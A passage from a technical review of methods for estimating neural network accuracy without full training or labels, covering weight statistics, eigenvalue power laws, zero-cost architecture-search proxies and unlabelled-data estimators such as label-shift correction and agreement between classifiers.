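| The final layer's 170 weights and offsets | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| 7 statistics of the whole network | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Training settings only | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

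On CIFAR-10, an r² of 0.984 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points. A neural network did nearly as well as the trees, but a weighted sum of the 56 statistics, passed through an S-shaped curve, reached an r² of only 0.73 on CIFAR-10. The final layer is a linear classifier on the embeddings from the earlier layers, and its weights predict accuracy about as well as the weights of the whole network. The training settings also predict accuracy well, which means that much of the variation can be predicted before training starts.

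These statistics cannot be what makes a network accurate. Shuffling the weights within a layer leaves all 56 statistics unchanged, so the predicted accuracy stays the same, but the shuffled network would almost certainly do little better than guessing. Even for the predictor that received every weight in order, shuffling the weights within the three convolutional layers changed the predicted accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points on average.

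The clearest pattern the team found by eye was that accurate networks often had a wide range of offsets in the first and last layers. All offsets started at zero, so a wide range means that training moved some of them a long way, but it doesn't show what the network learned.

### Telling failed networks from working ones

Many of the networks had failed to learn anything. On three of the collections, the most common accuracy was about 10%, which is what guessing gives with ten equally common classes. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained with two of the three optimisers, the largest offset in the final layer was below 0.1 in every network with near-chance accuracy and above 0.1 in all the others.

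Unterthiner and colleagues do not give an r² for the working networks alone, but a hypothetical example shows how much the failed networks could contribute to the overall r². If half the CIFAR-10 networks were 10% accurate and the rest averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the overall spread would be about the same as in the real collection. Knowing only whether each network had failed would then give an r² of 0.91, but reaching 0.984 would require an r² of at least 0.83 among the working networks.

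Detecting failed networks could account for most of the r², but the predictor very likely ranks working networks too. If it separated failed networks from working ones but ordered each group at random, Kendall's tau would be about 0.5 for groups of equal size. On new networks from the same collection, tau was between 0.85 and 0.93.

Predictors fitted to one collection also ranked networks from the other collections, with a tau between 0.60 and 0.80. The lowest tau is not far above 0.5, so part of this success may come from detecting failed networks. The predicted accuracies themselves were often wrong, probably because typical accuracy differs between collections. For example, most MNIST networks were more than 60% accurate, while no CIFAR-10 network was.

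The hardest test used 216 much larger networks, 32-layer ResNets trained on colour CIFAR-10 images. The predictor used only the final layer's 14 statistics and had been fitted to the small CIFAR-10 networks. For the three widths of ResNet, its predictions had a tau of 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 with test accuracy. Ranking the same networks by training accuracy gave 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64. The weights contain some information that carries over to other architectures, but training accuracy is a better predictor when it is available.

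### Forecasting accuracy during training

Weights can also help forecast a network's final accuracy before training finishes. Yamada and Morimura (2016) did this for convolutional networks on three image datasets in *Weight Features for Predicting Future Model Performance of Deep Neural Networks*. A random forest that used features of the early weights gave better predictions than the learning curve. On all three datasets, the most important feature described how the weights in the last convolutional layers had changed.

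More recent results suggest that the weights often add little to an ordinary training log. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, recorded 23,788 training runs of 15 epochs each. They predicted final accuracy from the first five epochs and the training settings, with an r² of 0.92 to 0.99. They also tested two internal measures: the growth of the weights and the consistency of the gradients, which are the directions in which training pushes the weights. Adding both to the loss and accuracy curves raised r² by 0.005 to 0.06.

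In weight-space learning, a neural network takes another network's weights as input. One such system, SANE, cuts the weights into short pieces, compresses them into lists of 128 numbers, and learns to reconstruct the original weights from those lists. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, 2026) used these numbers to forecast final accuracy in nine collections of image networks. In six of the nine, SANE's best forecasts had smaller errors than the best forecasts from simple weight statistics.

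They then replayed the recorded training runs, ranking the networks every five epochs and dropping those with the lowest predicted accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the best remaining network was than the best in the original collection.

| Basis for the ranking | Six collections of convolutional networks | Three collections of ResNets and vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
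| Current accuracy | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| Accuracy and loss so far | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Weight statistics | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy, loss and weight statistics | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy, loss and averaged SANE numbers | 0.6 | 1.9 |

In the convolutional collections, the best networks were almost equally accurate, so a better forecast could help little. In the other three, accuracy varied widely and current accuracy was a poor predictor. Most of the improvement there came from the accuracy and loss history, and weight statistics reduced the remaining gap from 0.5 to 0.2 points. SANE's smaller forecasting errors did not lead to better choices, because pruning depends mainly on ranking networks correctly near the cut-off.

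In one collection, the ResNets differed mainly in width, and the weight statistics identified the best ones almost perfectly. Städeli and colleagues warn that the statistics may partly encode the width or the training settings, so they should be compared with a predictor given that information directly. SANE's numbers are harder to interpret because none of them has a defined meaning. Some of its best forecasts came from predictors that kept the parts of a network separate, which suggests that the relations between those parts matter.

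### The power law in a layer's eigenvalues

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed a different approach, which needs no meta-dataset of trained networks. It starts from one layer's weight matrix W, with N rows, and computes the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer amplifies inputs along one direction. In well-trained networks, the number of eigenvalues of a given size often falls off as a power law:

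density of eigenvalues at λ ∝ λ^(−α)

Doubling λ cuts the density to a quarter if α is 2 and to a sixteenth if α is 4, so a smaller α means that more of the eigenvalues are very large. A purely random matrix has no such tail, so the tail is evidence of correlations that the weights acquired in training. A program called WeightWatcher finds α by trying different starting points for the tail and keeping the one where a power law fits best.

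According to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), an α above 5 or 6 indicates a nearly random layer and an α below 2 indicates overfitting. Between these limits, networks with a smaller α tend to be better. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes tracking α in each layer of a language model to guide training and choose between versions.

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, compared published image networks using a weighted version, the average of α · log λ_max over all layers, where λ_max is a layer's largest eigenvalue. Its r² with test error was between 0.89 and 0.98 in four series of networks. But three of the series had only four to six networks, and each r² was computed on the same networks used to fit the line. In two of the series, log λ_max alone did better. A broader comparison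 included only architectures for which the measures already correlated positively with test error, so it cannot show how often they fail.

The weighted version ranked two language models with the same architecture in the wrong order. OpenAI trained GPT on poorer data than GPT-2 small, yet GPT had the better score, 7.0 against 9.6 (lower is better). In many of GPT's layers, the largest eigenvalue was unusually small, which lowered the score. α alone gave the right order. It reached 12 in some of GPT's layers but stayed at or below 6 throughout GPT-2 small.

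Whether a low α is a good sign can depend on which networks are compared. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, examined about 150 image networks. Among networks of the same depth, a lower average α went with higher accuracy. When they pooled all depths, this relation reversed for the networks trained on SVHN. The size of the largest eigenvalues showed the opposite pattern, rising with accuracy at a fixed depth and falling with it when depths were pooled. Such a reversal, called Simpson's paradox, disappeared with the weighted version of α, which combines the two measures.

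The worse of two networks of the same size can also have more layers with a low α. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared a standard language model with a variant that limits the size of its activations instead of normalising them. In one comparison, 92% of the variant's layers had an α below 6, against 64% of the standard model's, but the variant's loss on validation text was 28% higher.

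Some changes to the weights alter a score without affecting accuracy. Many networks use ReLU activations, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights and offsets by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But λ_max becomes 100 times larger in the first layer and 100 times smaller in the second. With base-10 logarithms, if α is 2 in the first layer and 4 in the second, the sum behind the weighted score falls by 4. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change α, but rescaling individual neurons in the same way can change it. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) criticises data-free measures for this lack of invariance.

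α is easier to interpret than 56 statistics, because it can point to a particular layer that looks poorly trained. It doesn't explain why a heavy tail should make a network accurate. A theory called *SETOL* (2025) addresses the link, but it takes as a key assumption that the parts of a layer that generalise are concentrated in the tail.

### Prototypes made by the network itself

Dean and Sarkar (2023), in *Fantastic DNN Classifiers and How to Identify them without Data*, use a network's weights to generate an artificial example of each class. They start from a random image and adjust its pixels step by step, keeping the weights fixed, until the network confidently assigns it to the chosen class. Unlike a class mean, this prototype comes from no real example. They then compute the embedding of each prototype and compare every pair:

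score = 1 − average cosine between the prototypes' embeddings

The score is high when the network represents its classes with different sets of neurons. To test the score, Dean and Sarkar trained one 18-layer ResNet on each of three datasets, raising the share of training images from 25% to 100% in seven stages. The Pearson correlation between the score and test accuracy was 0.97 on CIFAR-100, 0.97 on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. A second score measures how far each prototype's embedding moves when a small change to the image makes the network misclassify it. Its correlations with test accuracy were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.82, in the same order.

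Each correlation is computed from only seven points in a single training run, in which the number of images and the training time rose together. Almost anything that changes steadily during such a run would correlate strongly with accuracy. The share of training images used has a correlation with accuracy above 0.99 on all three datasets, which is higher than the score's correlation.

The score is much less informative across datasets. The final Tiny ImageNet network scored 0.845 with 53% accuracy, while the final CIFAR-10 network scored 0.829 with 94%. Across all 21 published points, the Pearson correlation between score and accuracy is only 0.53. This is partly because the average includes each prototype's comparison with itself, which limits the score to 0.9 for ten classes but to 0.995 for 200. Leaving out these comparisons puts CIFAR-10 ahead of Tiny ImageNet, at 0.92 against 0.85. But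 CIFAR-100, with 72% accuracy, then scores 0.82 and still ranks below Tiny ImageNet.

The score has a clear geometric meaning, like the mean cosine between class means in the short formula. Testing whether separation between the prototypes helps explain accuracy would require networks trained on the same number of images for the same length of time, but whose prototypes differ in similarity.

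## Can architectures be ranked before training?

An architecture's design and its behaviour with random weights give some indication of how accurate it will be after training. Among similar architectures, the best methods rank candidates well enough to avoid most of the training. But few scores rank architectures consistently better than the number of parameters (weights and offsets) does, and a score that works for one set of architectures can fail for another.

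### Why architecture search is expensive

Neural architecture search automates the design of networks. An engineer defines a search space, which is the set of architectures to consider, and a program looks for the most accurate one. Training a candidate is the most reliable way to judge it, but there may be thousands of candidates, and each can take hours or days to train. *Neural Architecture Search without Training* (Mellor, Turner and colleagues, 2020) notes that one search from 2017 used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for 28 days.

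Researchers can test search methods with little computation on benchmarks where every architecture has already been trained. The networks in *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) repeat a small block with four nodes. Each of the six connections between the nodes performs one of five operations, such as a convolution. That allows 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, and the benchmark gives the accuracy of each on three image datasets. An older benchmark, NAS-Bench-101, has 423,624 architectures trained on CIFAR-10. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that training them all takes roughly 25 years on a TPU, Google's machine learning chip.

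### Predictors fitted to trained networks

TAPAS, the predictor by Istrate and colleagues, estimates accuracy from a description of the architecture and a measure of the dataset's difficulty. The description lists each layer's type, its number of weights and how much it changes the size of the data, along with the network's depth, memory use and computation up to that layer.

The predictor is a neural network designed for sequences, and it works through the layers in order. At each step it takes the descriptions of two neighbouring layers and its own accuracy estimate for a network that ends at the first, then estimates the accuracy of a network that ends at the second. It starts from the accuracy of guessing. Istrate and colleagues trained their example networks one layer at a time, so they had a measured accuracy for every shortened version.

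TAPAS measures the difficulty of a new dataset by the accuracy of a probe net trained on it for ten epochs. It then fits its predictor to networks from past datasets whose probe nets came within 0.05 of that accuracy, which takes a few minutes. TAPAS tests this by leaving out each of 11 real datasets in turn, and reports that the predictions were not much worse than for datasets the predictor had already seen. The collection of past datasets also included eight ImageNet subsets of varying difficulty, so a close match was probably available in most cases.

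Istrate and colleagues then repeated an existing evolutionary search with TAPAS in place of training. The new search evaluated 20,000 changes to architectures in 400 seconds on one GPU, whereas the original had taken 256 hours on 250 GPUs. After training, the best of the selected networks reached 93.67% on CIFAR-10 and 81.01% on CIFAR-100. The same paper cites another search that had reached 97.11% on CIFAR-10 in 10 hours on one GPU. IBM made TAPAS part of NeuNetS, a service that designs networks for customers' data (Istrate, 2018, *Predicting the accuracy of a neural network prior to training*).

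Wen and colleagues train a random sample of architectures, fit a regression that predicts accuracy, and then train only the architectures with the highest predictions. They fit the regression to one search space and one dataset, so it needs no difficulty measure, but each new task requires a new sample of trained networks.

The regression treats an architecture as a graph in which the nodes are operations and the arrows show where data flows. Each node starts with a vector that identifies its operation. A step called a graph convolution then updates every node's vector by combining it with those of its neighbours:

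V′ = ½ · ReLU(A·V·W₁) + ½ · ReLU(Aᵀ·V·W₂)

V contains the node vectors, A records which nodes are connected, and W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. One term passes information along the arrows and the other passes it against them. After three steps, each vector depends on operations up to three arrows away. The predictor averages the node vectors and converts the average into an accuracy, so the order in which the nodes are listed does not affect the prediction.

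On NAS-Bench-101, 172 trained networks, or 0.04% of the search space, were enough to train the predictor. Some designs in this space perform very badly, so a classifier filters out those likely to stay below 91% accuracy. Adding this filter cut the typical prediction error from about 1.4 to 0.8 percentage points. A search using the predictor reached a test accuracy of 94.04% after training about 220 networks, including the original 172, while a standard evolutionary search needed 5,000.

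For ImageNet, Wen and colleagues used a space of about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ architectures for mobile phones and trained 119 of them. On networks held back from fitting, Kendall's tau and r² between predicted and actual accuracy were both 0.65. They rose to 0.96 and 0.93 on ten further networks, but the team had chosen these ten to spread evenly across the range of predicted accuracy, which makes them easier to rank. The search found networks about as accurate as those from ProxylessNAS, a method whose candidates share the weights of one large network, but it used 47.5 times as much compute as a single ProxylessNAS search.

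### Scoring a network with random weights

Zero-cost proxies need no sample of trained networks. Mellor and colleagues measure how well an untrained network's activations separate a batch of images:

1. Give the network random weights and run the images through it. The team mostly used 128.
2. For each image, write down a 1 for every ReLU unit that is active and a 0 for every unit that is not. This is the image's code.
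3. For each pair of images, count the units on which their codes agree, and put the counts in a square table K. The diagonal contains the total number of units.
4. The score is the logarithm of the determinant of K.

A ReLU network applies the same linear function to all inputs that have the same code. Images with similar codes are probably harder for the network to learn to tell apart. Suppose a network has four units, and two images have the codes 1100 and 1101. The codes agree on three units, so the determinant is 4 × 4 − 3 × 3 = 7 and the score is ln 7, or 1.95. If the second code were 1010, they would agree on two units, and the score would rise to ln 12, or 2.48.

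Kendall's tau between this score and trained accuracy was 0.55 to 0.61 on the three datasets of NAS-Bench-201, but 0.29 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.22 in another search space. Replacing the images with random noise had little effect, so the score mostly measures the architecture rather than the dataset.

The score also depends on the network's size. Doubling the number of units doubles every entry of K if each pair of images still agrees on the same share of units. With 128 images, that adds 128 · ln 2, or about 89, to the score, although the network separates the images no better.

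A second group of proxies uses gradients. Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS*, adapted several from pruning, which removes unimportant weights from a network. One of them, SynFlow, needs no data. It replaces every weight θ with its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones, and adds up the outputs to get a total R. The score is

SynFlow = Σ θ · ∂R/∂θ

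where the sum covers all the weights. In a simple layered network without offsets or normalisation, R is the sum over all paths from input to output of the product of the weights along each path. Every path uses exactly one weight from each layer, so each layer's terms add up to R, and the score is R times the number of layers.

For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has four paths. If every weight is 0.5, each path contributes 0.25, R is 1 and the score is 2. A third hidden unit adds two paths and raises the score to 3. SynFlow directly rewards width and depth, and its calculation doesn't use the classes or the images.

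Another proxy, SNIP, does use a labelled batch. It adds up the absolute value of θ · ∂L/∂θ over all weights θ, where L is the loss. Each term approximates how much removing that weight would change the loss.

### Is a proxy better than counting parameters?

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested their proxies on four benchmarks, including one for language and one for speech. The table shows each proxy's Spearman correlation with trained performance. The Jacobian score, an earlier proxy by Mellor and colleagues, also compares how a network responds to different images.

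| Proxy | NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 | NAS-Bench-101 | Next-word prediction | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynFlow | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Jacobian score | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.56 | −0.38 |
| SNIP | 0.58 | 0.16 | −0.19 | −0.01 |

All three did best on NAS-Bench-201. Only SynFlow had a clearly positive correlation everywhere, and outside that benchmark it was modest.

*Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (2020) tested eight proxies and reports that all except the activation score ranked networks less well than parameter count did. In their top rankings, SynFlow favoured large networks too strongly, while SNIP and similar sums favoured designs without skip connections, the shortcuts that let data bypass a layer, because gradients in those designs grow to extreme sizes. The activation score favoured shallow networks and small filters, so it was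 poor at identifying the very best designs even when its overall ranking was good.

*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022), the largest of these comparisons, covers 13 scores on 28 combinations of search space and task. The activation score and FLOPs, a count of the arithmetic operations in one pass through the network, had the highest rank correlations overall. SNIP and another gradient proxy did well on NAS-Bench-201 but on average did worse than parameter count and FLOPs elsewhere.

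The activation score may have done well largely because it correlates with network size. Its Pearson correlation with the number of parameters was 0.74 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.95 on a third benchmark, NAS-Bench-301. Accuracy correlated much less with the number of parameters, at 0.09 and 0.47. Krishnakumar and colleagues tried to remove such biases by dividing a score by the sum of a constant and the property it was biased towards. For SynFlow and the number of active operations, this raised the Pearson correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71 in one case and left it at 0.76 in another. They had tuned the constant on the true accuracies, so even this small gain is optimistic.

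The distribution of the random starting weights can matter too. In tests on NAS-Bench-201, *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) found that the Spearman correlation of GraSP, another gradient proxy, fell from 0.54 to 0.11 when the weights came from a different distribution. SynFlow's correlation stayed at about 0.74.

### Combining proxies

*FENAS* (2026) argues that single proxies are unreliable because each usually reflects only one local property of an architecture. Combining several can therefore help. Krishnakumar and colleagues fitted boosted trees to 100 trained networks from NAS-Bench-201. The Spearman correlation on new networks was 0.64 when the input was a description of the architecture and 0.91 when it was the 13 scores. Using both was barely better than using the scores alone.

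The recent method *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes its first ranking without any trained networks. It ranks all the architectures by each of five scores: the number of parameters, SynFlow, the Jacobian score and two measures from an earlier method called AZ-NAS. It then converts each rank to a fraction between 0 and 1, with 1 for the best, and adds up the logarithms. A single very poor score counts heavily in this sum, so an architecture with fractions of 0.9 and 0.1 places below one with 0.5 and 0.5, although their averages are equal. If the ranking from one score conflicts strongly with the others across the whole search space, the method drops that score.

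An optional second stage trains 6.4% of the architectures for about 15% of the usual time, extrapolates their learning curves, and uses the results to correct the ranking of all the others. Yang and colleagues say this takes about 1% of the time needed to train every architecture. On NAS-Bench-201, that still equals about 150 full training runs, close to the 172 networks in Wen and colleagues' sample.

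They also reran 19 other methods, most under the same conditions. These are some of the results on CIFAR-100, where each method chose from random samples of 3,000 architectures.

| Method | Spearman correlation, all architectures | Accuracy of the chosen network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.73 | 70.7% |
| SynFlow | 0.76 | 71.5% |
| Activation score | 0.77 | 68.7% |
| AZ-NAS | 0.90 | 70.0% |
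| CoRA-NAS, first stage | 0.93 | 71.1% |
| CoRA-NAS, both stages | 0.95 | 73.3% |
| Best available | 1 | 73.4% |

AZ-NAS ranks the whole space of architectures far better than parameter count does, but the network it chose was no more accurate than the one chosen by parameter count, because a search depends on the order at the top of the ranking. The first stage of CoRA-NAS gained little over parameter count at the top, and most of the improvement came from partly training some of the networks.

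Yang and colleagues conclude that no single proxy reliably beats parameter count or FLOPs both in spaces where the wiring varies and in those where only the size varies. The first stage of their own method has the same weakness. In a space where only the layer widths differ, its Spearman correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for parameter count. The second stage raised the correlation to 0.89, the same as SynFlow's.

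### Evolving a proxy

Several teams have used programs to search for better proxies. EZNAS evolves them by genetic programming, the method that also produced the short formula for linear classifiers, and GreenMachine uses a similar evolutionary method. *GreenFactory* (2025) describes EZNAS's results as comparable to the state of the art and GreenMachine's as competitive.

*Bi-EZP* (2026) uses a large language model to guide a two-level search for proxies. One level changes a proxy's structure and the other adjusts its numerical values. The search builds proxies from statistics of untrained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and evaluates them by Kendall's tau between their scores and the networks' known accuracies.

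An evolved proxy is a fitted predictor, because choosing it requires a benchmark of trained networks. If larger networks perform better on that benchmark, the search may select a proxy that is just a complicated measure of parameter count.

These searches select expressions for how well they rank architectures, not for whether anyone can explain them. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) calls it an open question why even hand-designed proxies can or cannot estimate test accuracy. It notes that most gradient-based proxies come from pruning, where the aim was to compare weights within one network, not to compare networks. The same question applies to an evolved expression built from similar quantities, even if a person can read its operations.

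### From one search space to another

A proxy's score is not on an accuracy scale, so converting it into a predicted accuracy requires some trained networks from the same space, trained in the same way. The ranking may carry over to similar architectures, but the evidence for more distant ones is mixed. Abdelfattah and colleagues scored about 50 to 200 published networks per dataset, from many families. The Jacobian score failed on these networks, although it had been the second-best single proxy on NAS-Bench-201. SynFlow, SNIP and the size of the gradients still worked to some extent.

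Transformers and language models need separate tests. SynFlow gives no finite score for the attention blocks of vision transformers, so Yang and colleagues left it out for those models. Their combined ranking still achieved a Spearman correlation within about 0.03 of that of L-SWAG, a proxy designed for vision transformers. Both stages of their method were weak on a benchmark of recurrent language networks, an older design, and they claim robustness only for vision. Researchers have also begun to search for proxies specific to language models, such as *LPZero*, cited in *ZAPS* (2026).

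A ranking may not carry over to a new task even when the architectures stay the same. Krishnakumar and colleagues scored one set of architectures on several tasks, and all the proxies ranked them poorly on average for image reconstruction and room layout estimation. A score that hardly changes when noise replaces the images will rank the architectures in nearly the same order for every task, so it can be right only on tasks where the true order is close to that one.

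## Can accuracy be estimated on test data without labels?

Accuracy can be estimated without labels only by making an assumption about how the new data relate to the old, or about how the classifiers make mistakes. This is because the same unlabelled inputs could have different true labels, and a classifier's accuracy depends on which labels are right. A method's estimate is often within a few percentage points of the true accuracy when its assumption holds, but it can be off by 20 points when the assumption fails, usually without any warning.

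### Two labellings of the same data

Suppose a classifier predicts that 60 of 100 new photographs show cats and 40 show dogs. If every prediction is right, its accuracy is 100%. If 30 of the predicted cats are dogs, its accuracy is 70%. The photographs, embeddings and predictions are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only these gives the same estimate for both and is wrong for at least one. More unlabelled photographs don't help, because each of them could also be either a cat or a dog.

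Labelled data from the past help only if they share some property with the new data. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *LEAP*, write that predicting a classifier's performance would be "illusory" without assumptions about the data. Unlabelled data can't confirm such an assumption, though they can sometimes contradict it.

### When only the class frequencies change

Under label shift, also called prior probability shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, more patients have the disease during an epidemic, but the symptoms of those who have it may not change. Because the inputs within each class keep the same distribution, a classifier's error rate within each class also stays the same.

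Suppose a classifier labels 90% of sick patients as positive, which is its true-positive rate, and 20% of healthy patients, which is its false-positive rate. Both rates come from labelled validation data. On new, unlabelled data, it labels 55% of the patients as positive. If q is the unknown share of sick patients, then

0.55 = 0.90 · q + 0.20 · (1 − q)

so q = (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.5. Half the patients are sick. The classifier is right about 90% of them and about 80% of the others, so its accuracy is 85%. The full table of outcomes is:

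| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 45% | 10% | 55% |
| Predicted negative | 5% | 40% | 45% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

LEAP, the method of Volpi and colleagues, extends this calculation to any number of classes. With n classes, the table has n² unknown cells, and the correct predictions lie on its diagonal. Four groups of linear equations constrain the cells:

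- All the cells add up to 1.
- Each row adds up to the share of examples that received that predicted label, which anyone can count.
- Within each column, the cells have the same proportions as in the validation data. This is the label-shift assumption.
- Each column adds up to the estimated frequency of that class.

That makes (n + 1)² equations, or 16 for the nine cells of a three-class problem. With unlimited data the equations would be consistent, but chance makes them conflict slightly. The simplest version, S-LEAP, multiplies each column of the validation table by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old one. The most accurate version, O-LEAP, finds the table that comes closest to satisfying all the equations. The completed table also gives measures other than accuracy, such as the F1 score.

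The class frequencies can come from the calculation above, but Volpi and colleagues got better results with a second classifier. They trained it on the validation data, then found the mix of classes that best reproduces that classifier's predicted probabilities on the new data.

LEAP was tested on 29 two-class datasets and 24 with more classes, using logistic regression and four other kinds of classifier. Each dataset supplied 1,000 test samples of 100 examples with random class proportions. O-LEAP had the smallest error, or one statistically indistinguishable from it, more often than any other method. Its strongest competitor was difference of confidences (DoC), which uses labelled samples with artificial shifts to learn how changes in a classifier's average confidence relate to changes in its accuracy.

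Apart from chance differences, these samples differed from the training data only in their class proportions, so LEAP's assumption held by design. But when there were many classes, the errors of LEAP and the other methods grew with the size of the shift. When the shift was very small, reusing the validation accuracy often worked better. On the two-class datasets, the confidence intervals for both O-LEAP and DoC contained the true accuracy too rarely, and O-LEAP's contained it less often than DoC's.

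The estimate can be badly wrong if the error rates change. Suppose half the patients are sick, but a new strain causes milder symptoms and the classifier now detects only 70% of them. It labels 45% of all patients as positive. The calculation then gives 36% for the share of sick patients and 84% for the accuracy, when the true accuracy is 75%. For any valid class frequencies, the estimate is a weighted average of 90% and 80%, so it could not fall to 75%. The mistake can't be detected from the predictions, because any positive share from 20% to 90% is consistent with the assumed error rates.

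### When only the mix of inputs changes

Another common assumption is that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A camera system might be 95% accurate by day and 70% accurate at night. If 80% of the labelled images are from daytime, its accuracy on them is 90%. If only half the new images are from daytime, its accuracy falls to 82.5%.

Importance weighting generalises this calculation. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* explains, each labelled example is weighted by how common its features are in the new data divided by how common they were in the old. The estimate is the weighted accuracy on the labelled examples. The method can't work for kinds of input that the labelled data don't contain, such as night images, because there are no examples of them to weight.

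This assumption usually conflicts with label shift. Suppose 10% of the patients in the validation data were sick, and a third of the positive predictions and 98.6% of the negative ones were correct. If we use the predicted label as the only feature and assume that these shares stay the same, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 0.55 × 33.3% + 0.45 × 98.6%, or 63%. Assuming label shift instead gave 85%. To choose between the two estimates, we need to know how the data arise. In an epidemic, a positive prediction becomes more likely to be right, so 85% is the better estimate.

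Real data can violate both assumptions, so *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* addresses cases in which the population changes and the data also have quality problems, such as recording errors.

### When each class's scores follow a bell curve

A linear classifier's scores are weighted sums of many features, and within each class such sums are often approximately Gaussian. Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II*, used this to evaluate a classifier from unlabelled scores. With two classes, a histogram of the scores is then the sum of two bell curves. If the class frequencies are known, the method finds the centres and widths that make the observed scores most probable.

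Suppose 70% of examples are negative and 30% positive, and the classifier predicts positive when the score is above zero. In the best fit, the negative curve is centred at −1 and the positive curve at 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Then 84% of the negative curve lies below zero and 98% of the positive curve above it, so the accuracy is 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 98%, or 88%.

We can also use the class frequencies to tell which curve belongs to which class. If the classes were equally common, the same two curves would give an accuracy of 91%, but swapping the classes assigned to them would fit the data equally well and give an estimate of 9%. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of unlabelled examples grows, if the scores are Gaussian and the class frequencies are known and unequal. Knowing which class is more common is enough,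 since the frequencies themselves can be estimated from the fit.

LEAP assumes the error rates are known and estimates the class frequencies. This method usually does the reverse, so it could detect a fall in the true-positive rate that LEAP would miss. Assuming known class frequencies is realistic for some problems, such as those involving the letters of English text or a disease whose prevalence is well documented.

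On real data, the team estimated log loss, the penalty that logistic regression minimises, instead of accuracy. They trained logistic regression to separate two newsgroup topics, then tested it on different subtopics. In six tests, the estimated log loss differed by 1% to 4.4% from the value computed from the true labels. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about accuracy, because two classifiers with the same log loss can make different numbers of mistakes.

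The Gaussian assumption looked reasonable in histograms of scores for text, handwritten digits and faces. It was less reliable for classifiers that give most features a weight of zero, because their scores are sums of only a few features. Mai and Liao's results on informative factors suggest the assumption can also be unreliable when the classifier uses many features, if the few most important ones are far from Gaussian.

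### When classifiers make independent mistakes

Two accurate classifiers that make unrelated mistakes agree on most examples, and weaker ones agree less often, so agreement between classifiers is evidence of their accuracy. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows how to estimate the accuracies of three or more two-class classifiers from their predictions alone.

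The calculation is easiest when the classes are equally common and each classifier is equally accurate on both. Let sᵢ be twice the accuracy of classifier i, minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Let aᵢⱼ be twice the share of examples on which classifiers i and j agree, minus 1. If their mistakes are independent within each class, then

aᵢⱼ = sᵢ · sⱼ

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of a are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels s₂ and s₃:

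s₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

Classifier 1 is therefore 90% accurate, and the same method gives 80% and 70% for the others. But s₁ = −0.8 also solves the equations, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. This is the problem of two labellings again. Assuming that most of the classifiers are better than chance rules out the second set of accuracies.

The general method replaces agreement with the covariance between predictions, which allows for classes of unequal frequency and different error rates in each class. If the class frequencies are unknown, the method estimates them from how the predictions of three classifiers at a time vary together. The estimates' typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled examples. With more than two classes, the method can still estimate how often each classifier labels each class correctly, but not which wrong labels it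 assigns.

Independence is a strong requirement, because classifiers trained on similar data tend to make mistakes on the same examples. In the example, classifiers 1 and 2 would both be wrong on 2% of cases if their mistakes were independent. If they are both wrong on 7%, with the same accuracies, they agree on 84% of cases instead of 74%, and the calculation puts classifier 1's accuracy at 98% instead of 90%. Jaffe and colleagues found that their estimates were useful for combining ten real classifiers whose mistakes were not fully independent. Combining classifiers is a less demanding test than estimating each accuracy correctly, because a weighted vote can work well with imperfect weights.

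*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses logical constraints as well as agreement between classifiers to estimate accuracy. It uses classifiers from NELL, a system that learns facts from text, to decide whether a phrase names a city, an animal or something else. Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one is wrong. Constraints can also rule out the solution in which every answer is reversed, since a phrase that is neither a city nor an animal would then be both.

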